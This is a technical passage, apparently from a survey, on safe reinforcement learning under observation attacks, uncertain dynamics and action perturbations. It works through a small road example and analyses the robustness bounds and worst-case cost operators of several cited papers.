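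Wang and colleagues warned that strong duality might fail in the robust problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it does fail. An agent is either at home or away. At home, it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. When away, it always returns home on the next step. Each step at home earns one unit of reward, and each step away earns one unit of a second reward, whose worst-case total must reach a threshold.

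The main reward is lowest when leaving succeeds 75% of the time, while the second reward is lowest when it succeeds only 25% of the time. With γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, the best stationary policy tries to leave on 42.1% of its steps at home and guarantees a main reward of 1.727. The Lagrangian problem has a best value of 1.755, which no stationary policy attains. Ma and colleagues use a threshold of 1 in their illustration, but no policy in this example can guarantee more than 2/9, so a lower threshold shows the gap better.

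The gap in this example depends on when the agent tosses its coin. Suppose it tosses once, before the run, and with probability 0.45 tries to leave at every opportunity, and otherwise never tries. It then guarantees a second reward of 0.1 and a main reward of 1.755, which closes the gap. In the ordinary CMDP on the road, tossing once before the run gave the same averages as tossing at every visit to N, but with uncertain dynamics the averages can differ. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof of strong duality by Zhang and others (not the SA-MDP authors) that uses a different class of policies. Ganguly and colleagues describe that class as an ensemble of the policies learned so far.

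### Methods that avoid the Lagrangian

Even when duality holds, following the gradient of the Lagrangian can fail. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, construct a problem with two kernels in which the gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel at a poor policy. Small changes to that policy increase the Lagrangian, even though its value there is at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)) above the minimum. At γ = 0.9 this gap is about 1.7, compared with a maximum possible total cost of 10 for a policy.

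They therefore replaced the sum with a maximum. For a proposed bound y on the objective, their algorithm looks for a policy that meets both y and the cost limit by reducing the larger violation. An outer search then lowers y as far as possible. They claimed that this finds a near-optimal policy and that the number of evaluations needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, not an attack radius.

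An erratum to the paper withdraws this guarantee. The proof replaced a set by its convex hull, which can change the answer. For example, if y must be −1 or 1 and x can be anything between −1 and 1, the largest value of x·y is 1 for either choice of y. If y can also take values between −1 and 1, choosing y = 0 reduces this maximum to 0. According to the erratum, finding a near-optimal policy is also NP-hard, even when U is (s,a)-rectangular. The erratum does not withdraw the result about cancelling gradients.

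Ma and colleagues' algorithm also works without a multiplier. If a constraint is violated beyond a tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise it updates the policy to increase the reward, and keeps the best policy found so far. After T iterations, the expected shortfall from the best worst-case reward is at most of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the greatest total variation distance between any two kernels in U. The permitted constraint violation has the same form. For the slide, c is 0.2, so longer training cannot guarantee zero error. The first version of the paper omitted the c term, and the authors added it after a discussion with reviewers exposed a mistake in the proof.

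The new algorithm was tested on a grid where a short path to the target ran past obstacles and a longer one stayed clear of them. The agent's moves always succeeded in training but could slip in testing. The algorithm learned the longer path, while a version that ignored uncertainty learned the shorter one.

Ganguly and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee, that their method finds a policy that satisfies every constraint and is within ε of the best after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². Like Kitamura and colleagues, they minimise a maximum, but they avoid the outer search by fixing the weight on the objective in advance. On a small grid task, their method took 160 seconds, against 454 to 620 seconds for Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm, depending on the discount factor.

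This guarantee assumes that the optimal policy stays below the cost limit by a known margin. The road example violates this assumption, because its best robust policy uses the whole limit. Without a known margin, Ganguly and colleagues claim only that the violation is at most ε, after about 1/ε⁴ iterations. Both claims seem to conflict with the hardness result in the erratum, but they could be compatible with it if the problem becomes hard only at accuracies so fine that 1/ε² is enormous. The function that Ganguly and colleagues minimise has the same form as the one in Kitamura and colleagues' faulty proof, so the bounds need checking against the erratum. The measured times would be unaffected if the bounds turned out to be wrong.

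### Which transitions an attack can produce

Under an observation attack, the probability of moving from s to s' is

P(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s))·p(s'|s,a)

Grand-Clément uses the same sum, with π(a|s) in place of π(a|ν(s)), for the transition matrix of a policy that sees the true state. The weights π(a|ν(s)) are probabilities that add up to 1, so the next-state distribution is a mixture of the distributions that the available actions produce in s. The adversary can change the weights but cannot add other distributions to the mixture.

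On the dry road, both actions in F lead to F or N, so no false observation can take the vehicle from F to D in one step. In N, the two actions lead to D and F, and the adversary can only influence which action the policy chooses. This limit applies at every later step, which is why the attacked cost from F cannot exceed 4.737.

Changed dynamics are not subject to this limit. The slide can take a vehicle from F to D in one step, which no mixture of the nominal actions can do. If every action always led to D, each step would cost 1 and every policy would have an expected cost of 10. A false speed reading can make a car brake too late, but its brakes still work as designed, whereas on ice the car may not stop in time even with perfect readings and the best possible braking.

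### Copying an observation attack with a different kernel

For one fixed policy π and one fixed adversary ν, a change in the dynamics can reproduce the attacked sequence of states. Define a new kernel that gives the same result for every action a:

q(s'|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|ν(s))·p(s'|s,b)

If the agent sees the true state and acts under q, its next state has the distribution

Σ_a π(a|s)·q(s'|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|ν(s))·p(s'|s,b)

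because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1. The right-hand side is the next-state distribution under the attack. For a deterministic policy, a smaller change is enough: only the action π(s) has to behave like the action π(ν(s)).

When the cautious vehicle is in N and the adversary shows it F, it goes forward. A kernel in which going back from N always leads to D produces the same path: F, N, D, N, D and so on. The cost is also the same, 4.737, because it depends on entering D.

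The rewards differ. The attacked vehicle goes forward at every step and earns 10. The vehicle under the copying kernel still chooses back in N, which gives no reward, so it earns 5.263. A cost that depended on the action would differ too. If going forward in N incurred the cost, for example, the vehicle under the copying kernel would incur none.

The kernel that copies the attack on the cautious policy also fits only that policy. The vehicle that alternates between forward and back without using its sensor has no cost under any observation attack. Under this kernel, however, it slides into D every time it goes back from N and has a cost of 4.737.

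A robust CMDP with a policy-independent uncertainty set U cannot replace the SA-CMDP. To cover every policy, U would have to contain all the copying kernels. For each road state and each pair of different actions, some deterministic policy takes one action there and the other in a neighbouring state, so U must let each action produce the result of the other. If U is also rectangular, these swaps can happen in all three states at once. Going back can then always have the same result as going forward, so every policy has a worst-case cost of 4.737. No policy would satisfy κ = 1, although a vehicle that always goes back has zero cost under every observation attack. A smaller rectangular set would miss some attacks.

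### The same policies under both threats

False observations don't affect a policy that always goes back. Its reward is zero, and on a dry road its cost is also zero. But if back slides into D 20% of the time, the policy risks a slide at every step, and its expected cost is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

The cautious policy goes back only in N, so it risks a slide only on every second step. Starting from F, it reaches N after one step, and going back then adds an expected cost of 0.2. Whether it returns to F or slides into D, its next forward step takes it to N again. Its expected cost C satisfies

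C = 0.9·0.2 + 0.81·C

so C = 0.18/0.19 = 0.947. Its reward remains 5.263, because a vehicle in D earns as much from there on as one in F.

With κ = 1, the cautious policy satisfies the limit under the slide but violates it under false observations, where its cost is 4.737. The policy that always goes back does the opposite, so their ranking reverses between the two threats. If the slide has probability q, the cautious policy's cost is 4.737·q and the other policy's is 10·q. The cautious policy therefore always has the lower cost under the slide, and for q between 0.1 and 0.211 it is the only one of the two that satisfies the limit.

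The order need not always reverse. In Ma and colleagues' grid, the longer path kept the agent far enough from the hazard to make a slip less dangerous, and it would probably do the same for a modest error in the reported position. Distance from a hazard can help against both threats, whereas insensitivity to the sensor helps only against false observations.

### Action perturbations

An attacker or a fault may also change the action after the policy has chosen it. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) list control errors, external disturbances and attacks among the causes of such changes, and define an action-adversarial Markov decision process to model them. The policy sees the true state and chooses a, but the environment carries out a + δ, where no component of δ exceeds ε in size. Here ε limits the change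 in an action, such as a steering angle, so it is not comparable with an observation radius.

If every perturbed action is one the agent could have chosen, an action attack, like an observation attack, can produce only mixtures of existing transitions. Both attacks therefore have the same upper bound on cost. However, an action attack does not depend on how the policy responds to a false observation, so a policy that ignores its observations is immune to observation attacks but not to action attacks.

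Unlike an observation attack, an action attack can be represented by an uncertainty set that does not depend on the policy. For each state s, the set contains the kernels p(·|s,a+δ) for all permitted δ. If the attacker picks δ before seeing the sampled action, as in Nie and colleagues' model, the same δ applies to every action in that state and the set is s-rectangular. The reward and cost also depend on the executed action, so the set must include changes to them as well as to the transitions.

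Nie and colleagues train one value estimate for normal conditions and another that assumes the worst permitted perturbation at every later step. The two estimates sometimes favor opposite changes to the policy. When this happens, the version of their method for deterministic policies removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Kitamura and colleagues found the same kind of conflict between reward and cost, but Nie and colleagues' model has no cost limit.

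The road has only two actions, so an adversary can't shift an action by a small δ. An earlier model by Tessler and colleagues, which Nie and colleagues describe, fits better because the adversary's action has a fixed probability of replacing the agent's. The table below gives the expected reward and then the expected cost for three policies, starting from F. Each adversary chooses its interference to raise the cost.

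| Policy | No disturbance | False observations | Back slides 20% of the time | Adversary replaces 20% of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.263 / 0 | 10 / 4.737 | 5.263 / 0.947 | 6.211 / 0.947 |
| Always back | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0.305 |
| Alternate forward and back | 5.263 / 0 | 5.263 / 0 | 5.263 / 0.947 | 6.211 / 0.947 |

The slide and the replaced actions give the cautious policy the same cost, because both take the vehicle from N to D one time in five. The rewards differ because a replaced action is a real forward move and earns a reward of 1. The policy that always goes back does better under replaced actions than under the slide, because the adversary needs two successful replacements in a row to take the vehicle from F to D.

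The alternating vehicle stays within κ = 1 in every column. It does so despite the slide because a forward move leads to N from both F and D, so it does not need to distinguish F from D. Its alternating moves would stop matching its position if a backward move from N sometimes left it in N.

### Both threats at once

A designer who expects tampered sensors and uncertain dynamics can require the limit to hold for every combination:

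V_c(π∘ν, p) ≤ κ for every permitted adversary ν and every kernel p in U

Testing each threat separately does not establish this. Suppose the sensor reports the vehicle one state too close to the edge, showing N in F, and D in both N and D. On a dry road, the cautious vehicle starts in F, reads N, and keeps choosing to go back, so it never leaves F and its cost is 0. With accurate readings and the 20% slide, its cost is 0.947. Both costs are below the limit κ = 1.

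Together, the two faults give a cost of 3.759. The false reading makes the vehicle go back when it is in F, and eventually it slides into D. It then goes forward to N, misreads N as D, and goes forward again, so it alternates between N and D forever. The sensor error alone was harmless only because going back always worked. With the slide alone, the vehicle could tell when it had returned to N, which kept the slide tolerable.

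False readings can also look like changed dynamics in recorded data. When the adversary shows F at every visit to N, the attacked cautious vehicle always goes forward and records F, F, D, F, D and so on. A designer who fitted a transition model to this record would conclude that going forward from F usually leads to D. The road has not changed, and a larger uncertainty set around the wrong model would not reveal the faulty sensor.

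Some research is related to both threats. Zhang and colleagues report that Pattanaik and colleagues trained agents with observation attacks but mainly tested them against changes in the environment. Zhang and colleagues also cite an extension of robust MDPs to partially observed processes, where the agent has incomplete information and the model is uncertain. Neither covers the combined requirement above, which also includes a cost limit.

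| | Observation attack | Changed dynamics | Action perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is altered | The state reading that reaches the policy | The transition probabilities | The action after the policy has chosen it |
| What the agent sees | A false state ν(s) from B(s) | The true state | The true state |
| What it models | Tampered or faulty sensors, perception errors | Ice, wear, errors in the simulator | Control errors, faulty motors, tampered commands |
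| Which defence helps | Similar actions across B(s), training on false observations, an independent sensor | Training for the worst kernel in U, more data on the real transitions | Training against the worst permitted change to the action |

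## The attack radius and the cost it permits

The harm an observation adversary can do depends on the radius ε of its perturbation set, which is usually an ℓp ball around the true state:

B(s) = {s̃ : ‖s̃ − s‖_p ≤ ε}

For a difference x with d coordinates, the two common norms are

‖x‖_2 = √(x_1² + … + x_d²) and ‖x‖_∞ = max(|x_1|, …, |x_d|)

Under ℓ2, the coordinates share one limit of ε, so a large error in one leaves less room for error in the others. Each coordinate can be off by up to ε regardless of the others under ℓ∞, which makes the ball a hypercube.

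The box suits sensors because manufacturers usually specify the error of each reading separately. Adding a sensor does not shrink the error allowed in the others. The box also keeps the attacker's search simple, because after each search step the attacker clips any coordinate that has moved by more than ε.

The corners of the box can lie far from the true state, however. Zhang and colleagues attack a simulated humanoid with 376 coordinates at ε = 0.075. If every coordinate moves by that amount, the straight-line distance is 0.075 × √376 ≈ 1.45, about 19 times the radius of an ℓ2 ball with the same ε. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* accounts for this in its robot tests by matching one of its random-noise controls to the attack's ℓ2 size as well as its ℓ∞ radius.

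### Radii and their units

| Work | Task | Radius ε | What ε applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Car | 0.05 | Observation vector |
| | Drone, Ant | 0.025 | Observation vector |
| Demonstration-guided attack | CarCircle, CarRun, DroneRun | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | Raw coordinates |
| | DroneCircle | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | Raw coordinates |
| | MetaDrive (driving simulator) | 0.003, 0.005, 0.007 | Raw coordinates |
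| | Physical robot | 0.1, 0.2 | Encoded camera image, speed and yaw rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Walker2d | 0.05 | Normalised coordinates |
| | Hopper, Humanoid | 0.075 | Normalised coordinates |
| | Ant | 0.2 | Normalised coordinates |
| | Reacher | 1.5 | Normalised coordinates |
| | Atari games | 1/255 | Pixels scaled to 0–1 |

A four-legged robot called Ant appears twice, with attack radii of 0.025 and 0.2. The larger radius does not necessarily mean a stronger attack, because the two versions run in different simulators and the 0.2 applies after normalisation. Normalisation usually means subtracting a coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

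Suppose a robot's speed has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second and one of its joint angles has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. A normalised radius of 0.05 allows errors of 0.1 metres per second and 0.005 radians. A raw radius of 0.05 allows errors of 0.05 metres per second and 0.05 radians. The raw radius therefore allows half the error in speed but ten times the error in the angle, so neither attack is stronger overall.

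Even "raw" coordinates are ambiguous. In the demonstration-guided work, "raw" means before any normalisation inside the attacked controller, but a simulator may already have scaled the coordinates. If the simulator outputs speed as a fraction of 100 km/h, a radius of 0.005 is 0.5 km/h.

In the paper's CarRun and DroneRun tasks, a robot incurs a cost when its speed exceeds 1.5 or it strays more than 2 from the centre line. If the speed reading is in the same units as the attack radius, a radius of 0.05 is about 3% of the speed limit and 0.20 is about 13%.

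Liu and colleagues say they chose a larger radius for the car because its tasks are simpler and easier to train. Their radii of 0.05 and 0.025 are therefore benchmark settings, and a policy that withstands attacks within them may still fail with a real sensor.

The attacker's freedom also depends on which coordinates it can change. In both simulation benchmarks in the demonstration-guided work, the attacker can change all of them. But an attacker that falsifies a satellite position signal usually has no access to the wheel sensors.

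Some observations in the box are physically impossible. If a policy receives a vehicle's heading as a sine and a cosine, their squares must add up to 1. A vehicle pointing along the axis reads (0, 1), and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 allows (0.05, 1.05), whose squares add up to 1.105. Readings can also contradict each other over time. If a position reading is 5 centimetres too low and, a twentieth of a second later, 5 centimetres too high, the vehicle appears to move 2 metres per second faster than it really does, which will not match the speed reading. A policy that is safe against the whole box is also safe against its plausible part, but a simple consistency check might catch a successful attack found in the box.

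On the physical robot, ε is even harder to interpret. The policy receives 130 numbers, of which 128 come from a neural network that compresses the camera image and two are forward speed and yaw rate. A change of 0.1 in a compressed number doesn't correspond to a fixed change in pixels, and the altered numbers may not match any image the camera could take. The paper therefore assumes that the attacker has compromised the perception software, not fooled the camera. The robot's speed limit is 0.36 metres per second, so if the speed enters the policy unscaled, a radius of 0.1 is more than a quarter of the limit.

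### Setting ε from a sensor specification

Zhang and colleagues suggest bounded measurement error as a natural choice for B(s). Their example is a car that relies on an inexact GPS position and hits a wall. Turning an error specification into a radius takes a few steps.

Suppose a policy reads a vehicle's distance from the road edge and its speed. The distance sensor may have a constant bias of up to 3 centimetres, plus random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. For the speed sensor, the figures are 0.05 and 0.02 metres per second. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the engineer has to decide how often a reading may leave the ball. A run of 200 steps contains 400 readings, and a margin of 4.2 standard deviations keeps all of them inside with a probability of about 99%. The bounds are then

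distance: 0.03 + 4.2 × 0.01 = 0.072 metres

speed: 0.05 + 4.2 × 0.02 = 0.134 metres per second

If the policy normalises its inputs by dividing distance by 0.8 metres and speed by 2 metres per second, the bounds become 0.09 and 0.067. A single ε has to be 0.09 to cover both, which allows more error in speed than the sensor makes. A radius of 0.05, copied from a benchmark, would allow errors of only 4 centimetres and 0.1 metres per second, which a working sensor could exceed. The engineer can avoid the mismatch by dividing each coordinate by its own bound and setting ε = 1.

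This radius covers sensors that work as specified. An attacker can introduce larger errors, as long as the vehicle's checks accept them. If the vehicle compares its distance reading with a second sensor and raises an alarm at a difference of 20 centimetres, the error can be nearly 20 centimetres. The normalised radius for distance should then be about 0.25, almost three times the value from the specification.

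### A budget that grows during the attack

A fixed ball also lets the error jump from one side of the ball to the other in a single step. Xu and colleagues consider slower attacks. In one of their examples, a light beam aimed at a car's camera gradually brightens until the car mistakes the glare for a lane marking and steers into the oncoming lane. In another, an attacker pushes a warehouse robot's position signal further and further along one axis.

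With p_t as the perturbation at step t and ε̄_t as the allowance for the change since the previous step, their rule for linked perturbations is

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, with ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α·‖p_{t−1}‖

Because α is positive, larger perturbations raise the allowance faster, so the attack can accelerate.

With α = 0.2, an initial allowance of 0.01 and no perturbation at the start, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction reaches a perturbation of 0.010 after one step, 0.022 after two and 0.062 after four. The last of these is already outside a ball of radius 0.05. By the tenth step the perturbation is 0.92, and it keeps growing by about 56% per step. The rule therefore bounds the attack only if the perturbation must also stay within a fixed ball.

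Inside such a ball, the rule soon stops restricting the attacker, because each step adds to the allowance. If the attacker reaches the edge of the ball at step 4 and stays there, each further step adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. From step 12 the allowance exceeds 0.1, the full width of the ball, so the attacker can jump from one side to the other. For the rest of a 200-step run, it has the same choices as an attacker with a fixed ball.

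The rule prevents abrupt changes of direction, as Xu and colleagues say, but only at the beginning. A constant limit on the change per step (the same rule with α = 0) would prevent them throughout. With a limit of 0.01, the attacker would need five steps to build up an error of 0.05 and ten more to reverse it. This would better model a slow drift, or an attacker who must avoid triggering a jump detector.

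### Policy smoothness

For policies that choose at random, total variation distance measures how much a false observation changes what the policy does:

D_TV(π(·|s̃), π(·|s)) = ½·Σ_a |π(a|s̃) − π(a|s)|

The total variation distance lies between 0, when the two sets of action probabilities are identical, and 1, when they have no action in common. If a vehicle goes forward with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.7 in another, and otherwise goes backward, the distance is ½·(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

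A policy is L-Lipschitz if this distance never exceeds L times the distance between the two observations:

D_TV(π(·|s̃), π(·|s)) ≤ L·‖s̃ − s‖_p

A policy with a small L is smooth, meaning that its action probabilities change slowly with the observation. An attack within radius ε can change these probabilities by at most Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, a false observation changes the chosen action at most 5% of the time.

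The product Lε has no units. If an engineer measures position in centimetres instead of metres, ε becomes 100 times as large and L becomes 100 times as small. A statement about Lε therefore still holds after a change of units that would make a statement about ε alone meaningless. L depends on the norm, so L and ε must be measured in the same one.

Liu and colleagues use Gaussian policies, in which a neural network outputs an average action and the policy adds random noise with standard deviation σ. If a false observation moves the average by a small distance d, the total variation distance is about 0.4·d/σ. (Zhang and colleagues' formula gives twice this value, which corresponds to a definition without the factor ½.) With σ = 0.1, L = 1 allows the average action to move by only about 0.25 per unit change in the observation. Training often reduces σ, so L can rise even if the network's output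 becomes no more sensitive to the observation.

For a deterministic policy, even the slightest change in action gives a distance of 1, so no finite L exists if the action varies continuously with the observation. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding Gaussian noise to the action before measuring the distance. Operators who remove the noise at deployment lose any guarantee that depends on L.

### The cost of one false observation

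Liu and colleagues use L to bound the cost of an attack on a single state s, after which the agent again sees the truth. Let Q_c(s,a) be the expected cost of taking action a in s and then following the policy without an attack:

Q_c(s,a) = Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a)·[c(s,a,s') + γ·V_c^π(s')]

The attack changes only the weights on these costs, so the increase in expected cost is

Σ_a [π(a|ν(s)) − π(a|s)]·Q_c(s,a)

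This is at most the sum of the absolute differences times the largest Q_c:

≤ Σ_a |π(a|ν(s)) − π(a|s)| · max_a Q_c(s,a)

By definition, the sum is twice the total variation distance, and smoothness limits that distance to Lε:

≤ 2Lε · max_a Q_c(s,a)

It remains to bound Q_c. Let p_s be the highest probability, over all actions, of entering a state with a cost on the next step. The expected cost of that step is at most p_s·C_m, and the discounted cost of everything afterwards is at most γ·C_m/(1−γ). Hence

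increase ≤ 2Lε·(p_s·C_m + γ·C_m/(1−γ))

The road example shows how loose the bound is. Neighbouring states are a distance of 1 apart, and ε = 1. The cautious policy switches completely between F and N, so L = 1. In N, going forward always leads to D, so p_s = 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 × (1 + 9) = 20, but a single false reading in N adds a cost of only 1.

Two changes to the derivation close the gap. An attack that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same amount. At worst it moves a probability of D_TV from the cheapest action to the most expensive one, so

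increase ≤ D_TV · (max_a Q_c(s,a) − min_a Q_c(s,a))

In N, going forward costs 1 and going back costs 0, so this bound is 1. In F, a false reading also reverses the vehicle's action, but both actions have an expected cost of 0, so the bound is 0. An unstable policy is dangerous only in states where the choice of action affects the cost.

### The cost of an attack at every step

Under a continuing attack, the agent also reaches states it would otherwise seldom visit. Liu and colleagues account for this with a result from Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues, that compares the costs of two policies. Let δ be the largest one-step increase over all states. Then

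V_c^{π∘ν} − V_c^π ≤ δ/(1−γ) + 2γ·D_TV·δ/(1−γ)²

where D_TV is now the largest distance over all states. The first term adds up an increase of δ at every step. The second allows for the change in which states the agent visits.

The one-step bound gives δ ≤ 2LεC_m·(max_s p_s + γ/(1−γ)). For D_TV, Liu and colleagues insert 2Lε, although their smoothness assumption already gives Lε, so the result is valid but looser than it needs to be. If the policy meets its cost limit without an attack, V_c^π is at most κ, and the episodic bound follows:

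V_c^{π∘ν} ≤ κ + 2LεC_m·(1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²)·(max_s p_s + γ/(1−γ))

With their discount factor of γ = 0.995 and their car radius of ε = 0.05, and with L = 1, C_m = 1 and max_s p_s = 1, the factors are

2LεC_m = 0.1

1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)² = 200 + 7,960 = 8,160

max_s p_s + γ/(1−γ) = 1 + 199 = 200

The product is 163,200, so the bound allows an attack to add about 163,000 to κ, even though the largest possible discounted cost, C_m/(1−γ), is only 200. In Liu and colleagues' Run tasks, C_m is 2 because a robot can cross a boundary and break the speed limit in the same step. This doubles both numbers, so their ratio stays the same.

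Even with κ = 0, the bound falls below 200 only when Lε is less than about 0.00125. At the car's radius, L must be below 0.025. The mean action of a Gaussian policy with σ = 0.1 could then change by only about 0.006 when the observation changes by 1, so the policy would hardly respond to its sensors.

The bound reduces to κ when L or ε goes to zero. Liu and colleagues call it tight for this reason, but the limit shows only that the bound is correct when the attack has no effect. Zhang and colleagues' earlier bound on lost reward is also loose. At the same discount, with a total variation distance of 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, that bound is 3,980, although the agent can lose at most 200.

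### Distance from danger

Liu and colleagues also conclude from p_s that a safe policy should stay far from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but p_s barely affects the episodic bound at this discount. Reducing max_s p_s from 1 to 0 changes the last factor from 200 to 199, which lowers the bound by half a percent, from 163,200 to 162,384.

If max_s p_s were 0, no action in any state could lead to a cost, so every policy would have zero cost under every attack. The bound would still be above 162,000, because the proof replaces the agent's future cost with C_m/(1−γ), the cost of a violation at every later step, even if no violation is possible. At a lower discount factor, future costs have less weight and p_s matters more. At γ = 0.5, the same change would halve the last factor.

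The advice is better stated in terms of the gap between the highest-cost and lowest-cost actions. When the agent is far from a hazard, it usually has time to correct a wrong action, so the gap is small.

### A sharper bound on the whole attack

A different argument gives a bound that never exceeds the largest possible cost. Imagine two copies of the agent that start in the same state, one under attack and one not. As long as they are in the same state, their random choices can be matched so that they take the same action with a probability of at least 1 − Lε, and the same action can then lead both to the same next state. The probability that they have separated by step t, counting from 0, is at most 1 − (1 − Lε)^(t+1). Until they separate, their costs are equal, and afterwards they differ by at most C_m per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

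V_c^{π∘ν} − V_c^π ≤ C_m·Lε / ((1−γ)·(1 − γ + γLε))

The table compares the two bounds on the added cost for γ = 0.995, C_m = 1 and max_s p_s = 1.

| Lε | Liu and colleagues' episodic bound | Bound from matched copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 163,200 | 182.6 |
| 0.005 | 1,992 | 100.3 |
| 0.00125 | 199.5 | 40.0 |
| 0.0001 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

At Lε = 0.05 the sharper bound is still 182.6 out of a possible 200, and an attack can reach it. One example is a vehicle driving along a cliff that never turns towards the edge unless it is attacked. At each step, a false observation makes it turn with a probability of 5%, and once it has fallen it incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Under a continuing attack, its expected cost equals the bound. With γ = 0.995 the agent's cost depends on roughly 200 steps, and a 5% chance per step makes a fall almost certain over that many steps.

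Smoothness alone therefore gives a weak guarantee over a long run. To keep the added cost below 1, even the sharper bound requires Lε to be at most about 0.000025. A stronger guarantee has to use information about the particular environment, such as whether the agent can recover from a wrong action.

Halving the policy's sensitivity L has the same effect on the bounds as halving the radius ε, so two policies tested at the same radius may face very different risks. The designer cannot make L arbitrarily small, though, because the task requires the policy to respond to its observations.

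Suppose a vehicle should go forward with probability at least 0.95 when it is 1 metre from the road edge, and at most 0.05 when it is half a metre away. Its action probabilities must change by 0.9 over half a metre, so L is at least 1.8 per metre. With a position error of up to 5 centimetres, Lε is at least 0.09. If the vehicle makes the same change over 3 metres, L can be as low as 0.3 per metre and Lε as low as 0.015. However, the vehicle then often turns back where the road is still safe, and earns less reward.

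## Worst-case cost of a fixed policy and the search for the best one

The bounds in the previous section are loose because they use little more than the policy's smoothness. For a task with few states and known transition probabilities, a short calculation gives the exact cost of the worst attack on a given policy. Finding the policy that does best under attack is much harder, and the answer depends on what "best" means.

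### One policy against one adversary

For a fixed π and a fixed ν, the cost equation given earlier amounts to one linear equation per state. When the adversary shows the cautious vehicle F at every visit to N, and the truth elsewhere, the equations are

V_c(F) = 0.9·V_c(N)

V_c(N) = 1 + 0.9·V_c(D)

V_c(D) = 0.9·V_c(N)

The last two equations give V_c(N) = 1 + 0.81·V_c(N), so the costs are again 5.263 from N and 4.737 from F or D.

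If there are too many states to solve the equations directly, one can start from any guess and apply the right-hand sides repeatedly. Liu and colleagues prove that this converges for both reward and cost. They argue that this justifies training on attacked trajectories, since a learner needs good value estimates to improve its policy. But the result only covers a given adversary, which may not be the worst one.

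### The worst-case cost operator

To find the worst adversary, let V be a guess at the worst-case cost from each state, and define an operator T that improves the guess:

(TV)(s) = max_{s̃∈B(s)} Σ_a π(a|s̃) · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) · [c(s,a,s') + γ·V(s')]

For each state, T adds the cost of the next step to the discounted estimate of later costs under every permitted false observation, and keeps the largest sum. Zhang and colleagues defined the operator for reward in 2020, using a minimum instead of a maximum, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to cost.

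T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For any one false observation, the cost of the next step is the same under both guesses, and the rest is γ times an average of that guess's values, so the two results differ by at most γd. This holds for every observation on the list, so the largest results also differ by at most γd.

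By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeatedly applying T then converges to the same values from any initial guess, and T leaves those values unchanged. They are the worst-case costs. An adversary attains them by showing the maximising observation in each state, and no adversary can exceed them.

The following calculation for the cautious vehicle uses the perturbation sets B(F) = {F, N}, B(N) = {F, N, D} and B(D) = {N, D}.

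| Applications of T | From F | From N | From D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.629 | 1.81 | 1.629 |
| 60 | 4.728 | 5.254 | 4.728 |
| Limit | 4.737 | 5.263 | 4.737 |

After one application, only a false reading in N appears harmful. From the second application onwards, the values also show that the adversary gains by reporting the true state in F and D, because the vehicle then returns to N. The worst adversary is therefore the one from the linear equations above.

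The largest error shrinks by 10% with each application, so it takes 60 applications to bring it below 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.995, the error may shrink by only 0.5% each time. Reducing it to a hundredth of its original size can then take 919 applications, compared with 44 for a discount factor of 0.9.

Xu and colleagues use a version of the operator for deterministic policies. It assigns a worst-case cost to each state and action, and a neural network can learn this cost from recorded transitions. They apply the cost limit to this worst-case value. Their definition takes the maximum over the actions an attacker can trigger in the next state, but their printed training target takes the minimum. This is probably a misprint, but in the road example the printed formula would give the cautious vehicle a worst-case cost of 0 from F.

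### The adversary's decision process

As noted earlier, an adversary that faces a frozen policy without memory has a Markov decision process of its own, whose actions are the false observations in B(s). Its transition probabilities and its expected gain per step are

p̂(s'|s,s̃) = Σ_a π(a|s̃) · p(s'|s,a)

ĉ(s,s̃) = Σ_a π(a|s̃) · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) · c(s,a,s')

In Zhang and colleagues' original version, the adversary gains whatever reward the agent loses. In Liu and colleagues' version, it gains the agent's cost instead. Both papers formally let the adversary show the agent any state, but observations outside B(s) carry such a large penalty that the best adversary never chooses one.

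Against the cautious vehicle, the adversary has these options:

| True state | Observation shown | Vehicle's action | Adversary's gain | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | forward | 0 | N |
| F | N | back | 0 | F |
| N | F or D | forward | 1 | D |
| N | N | back | 0 | F |
| D | D | forward | 0 | N |
| D | N | back | 0 | F |

In every state, one reading makes the vehicle go forward and another makes it go back, so the adversary has complete control of the vehicle.

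A finite, discounted Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and is optimal from every state. The same therefore holds for the worst adversary against a policy without memory. The attacker gains no advantage from randomness or memory, and the engineer doesn't need to search for a different adversary for each starting state. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "worst-case policy" for the behaviour this adversary produces.

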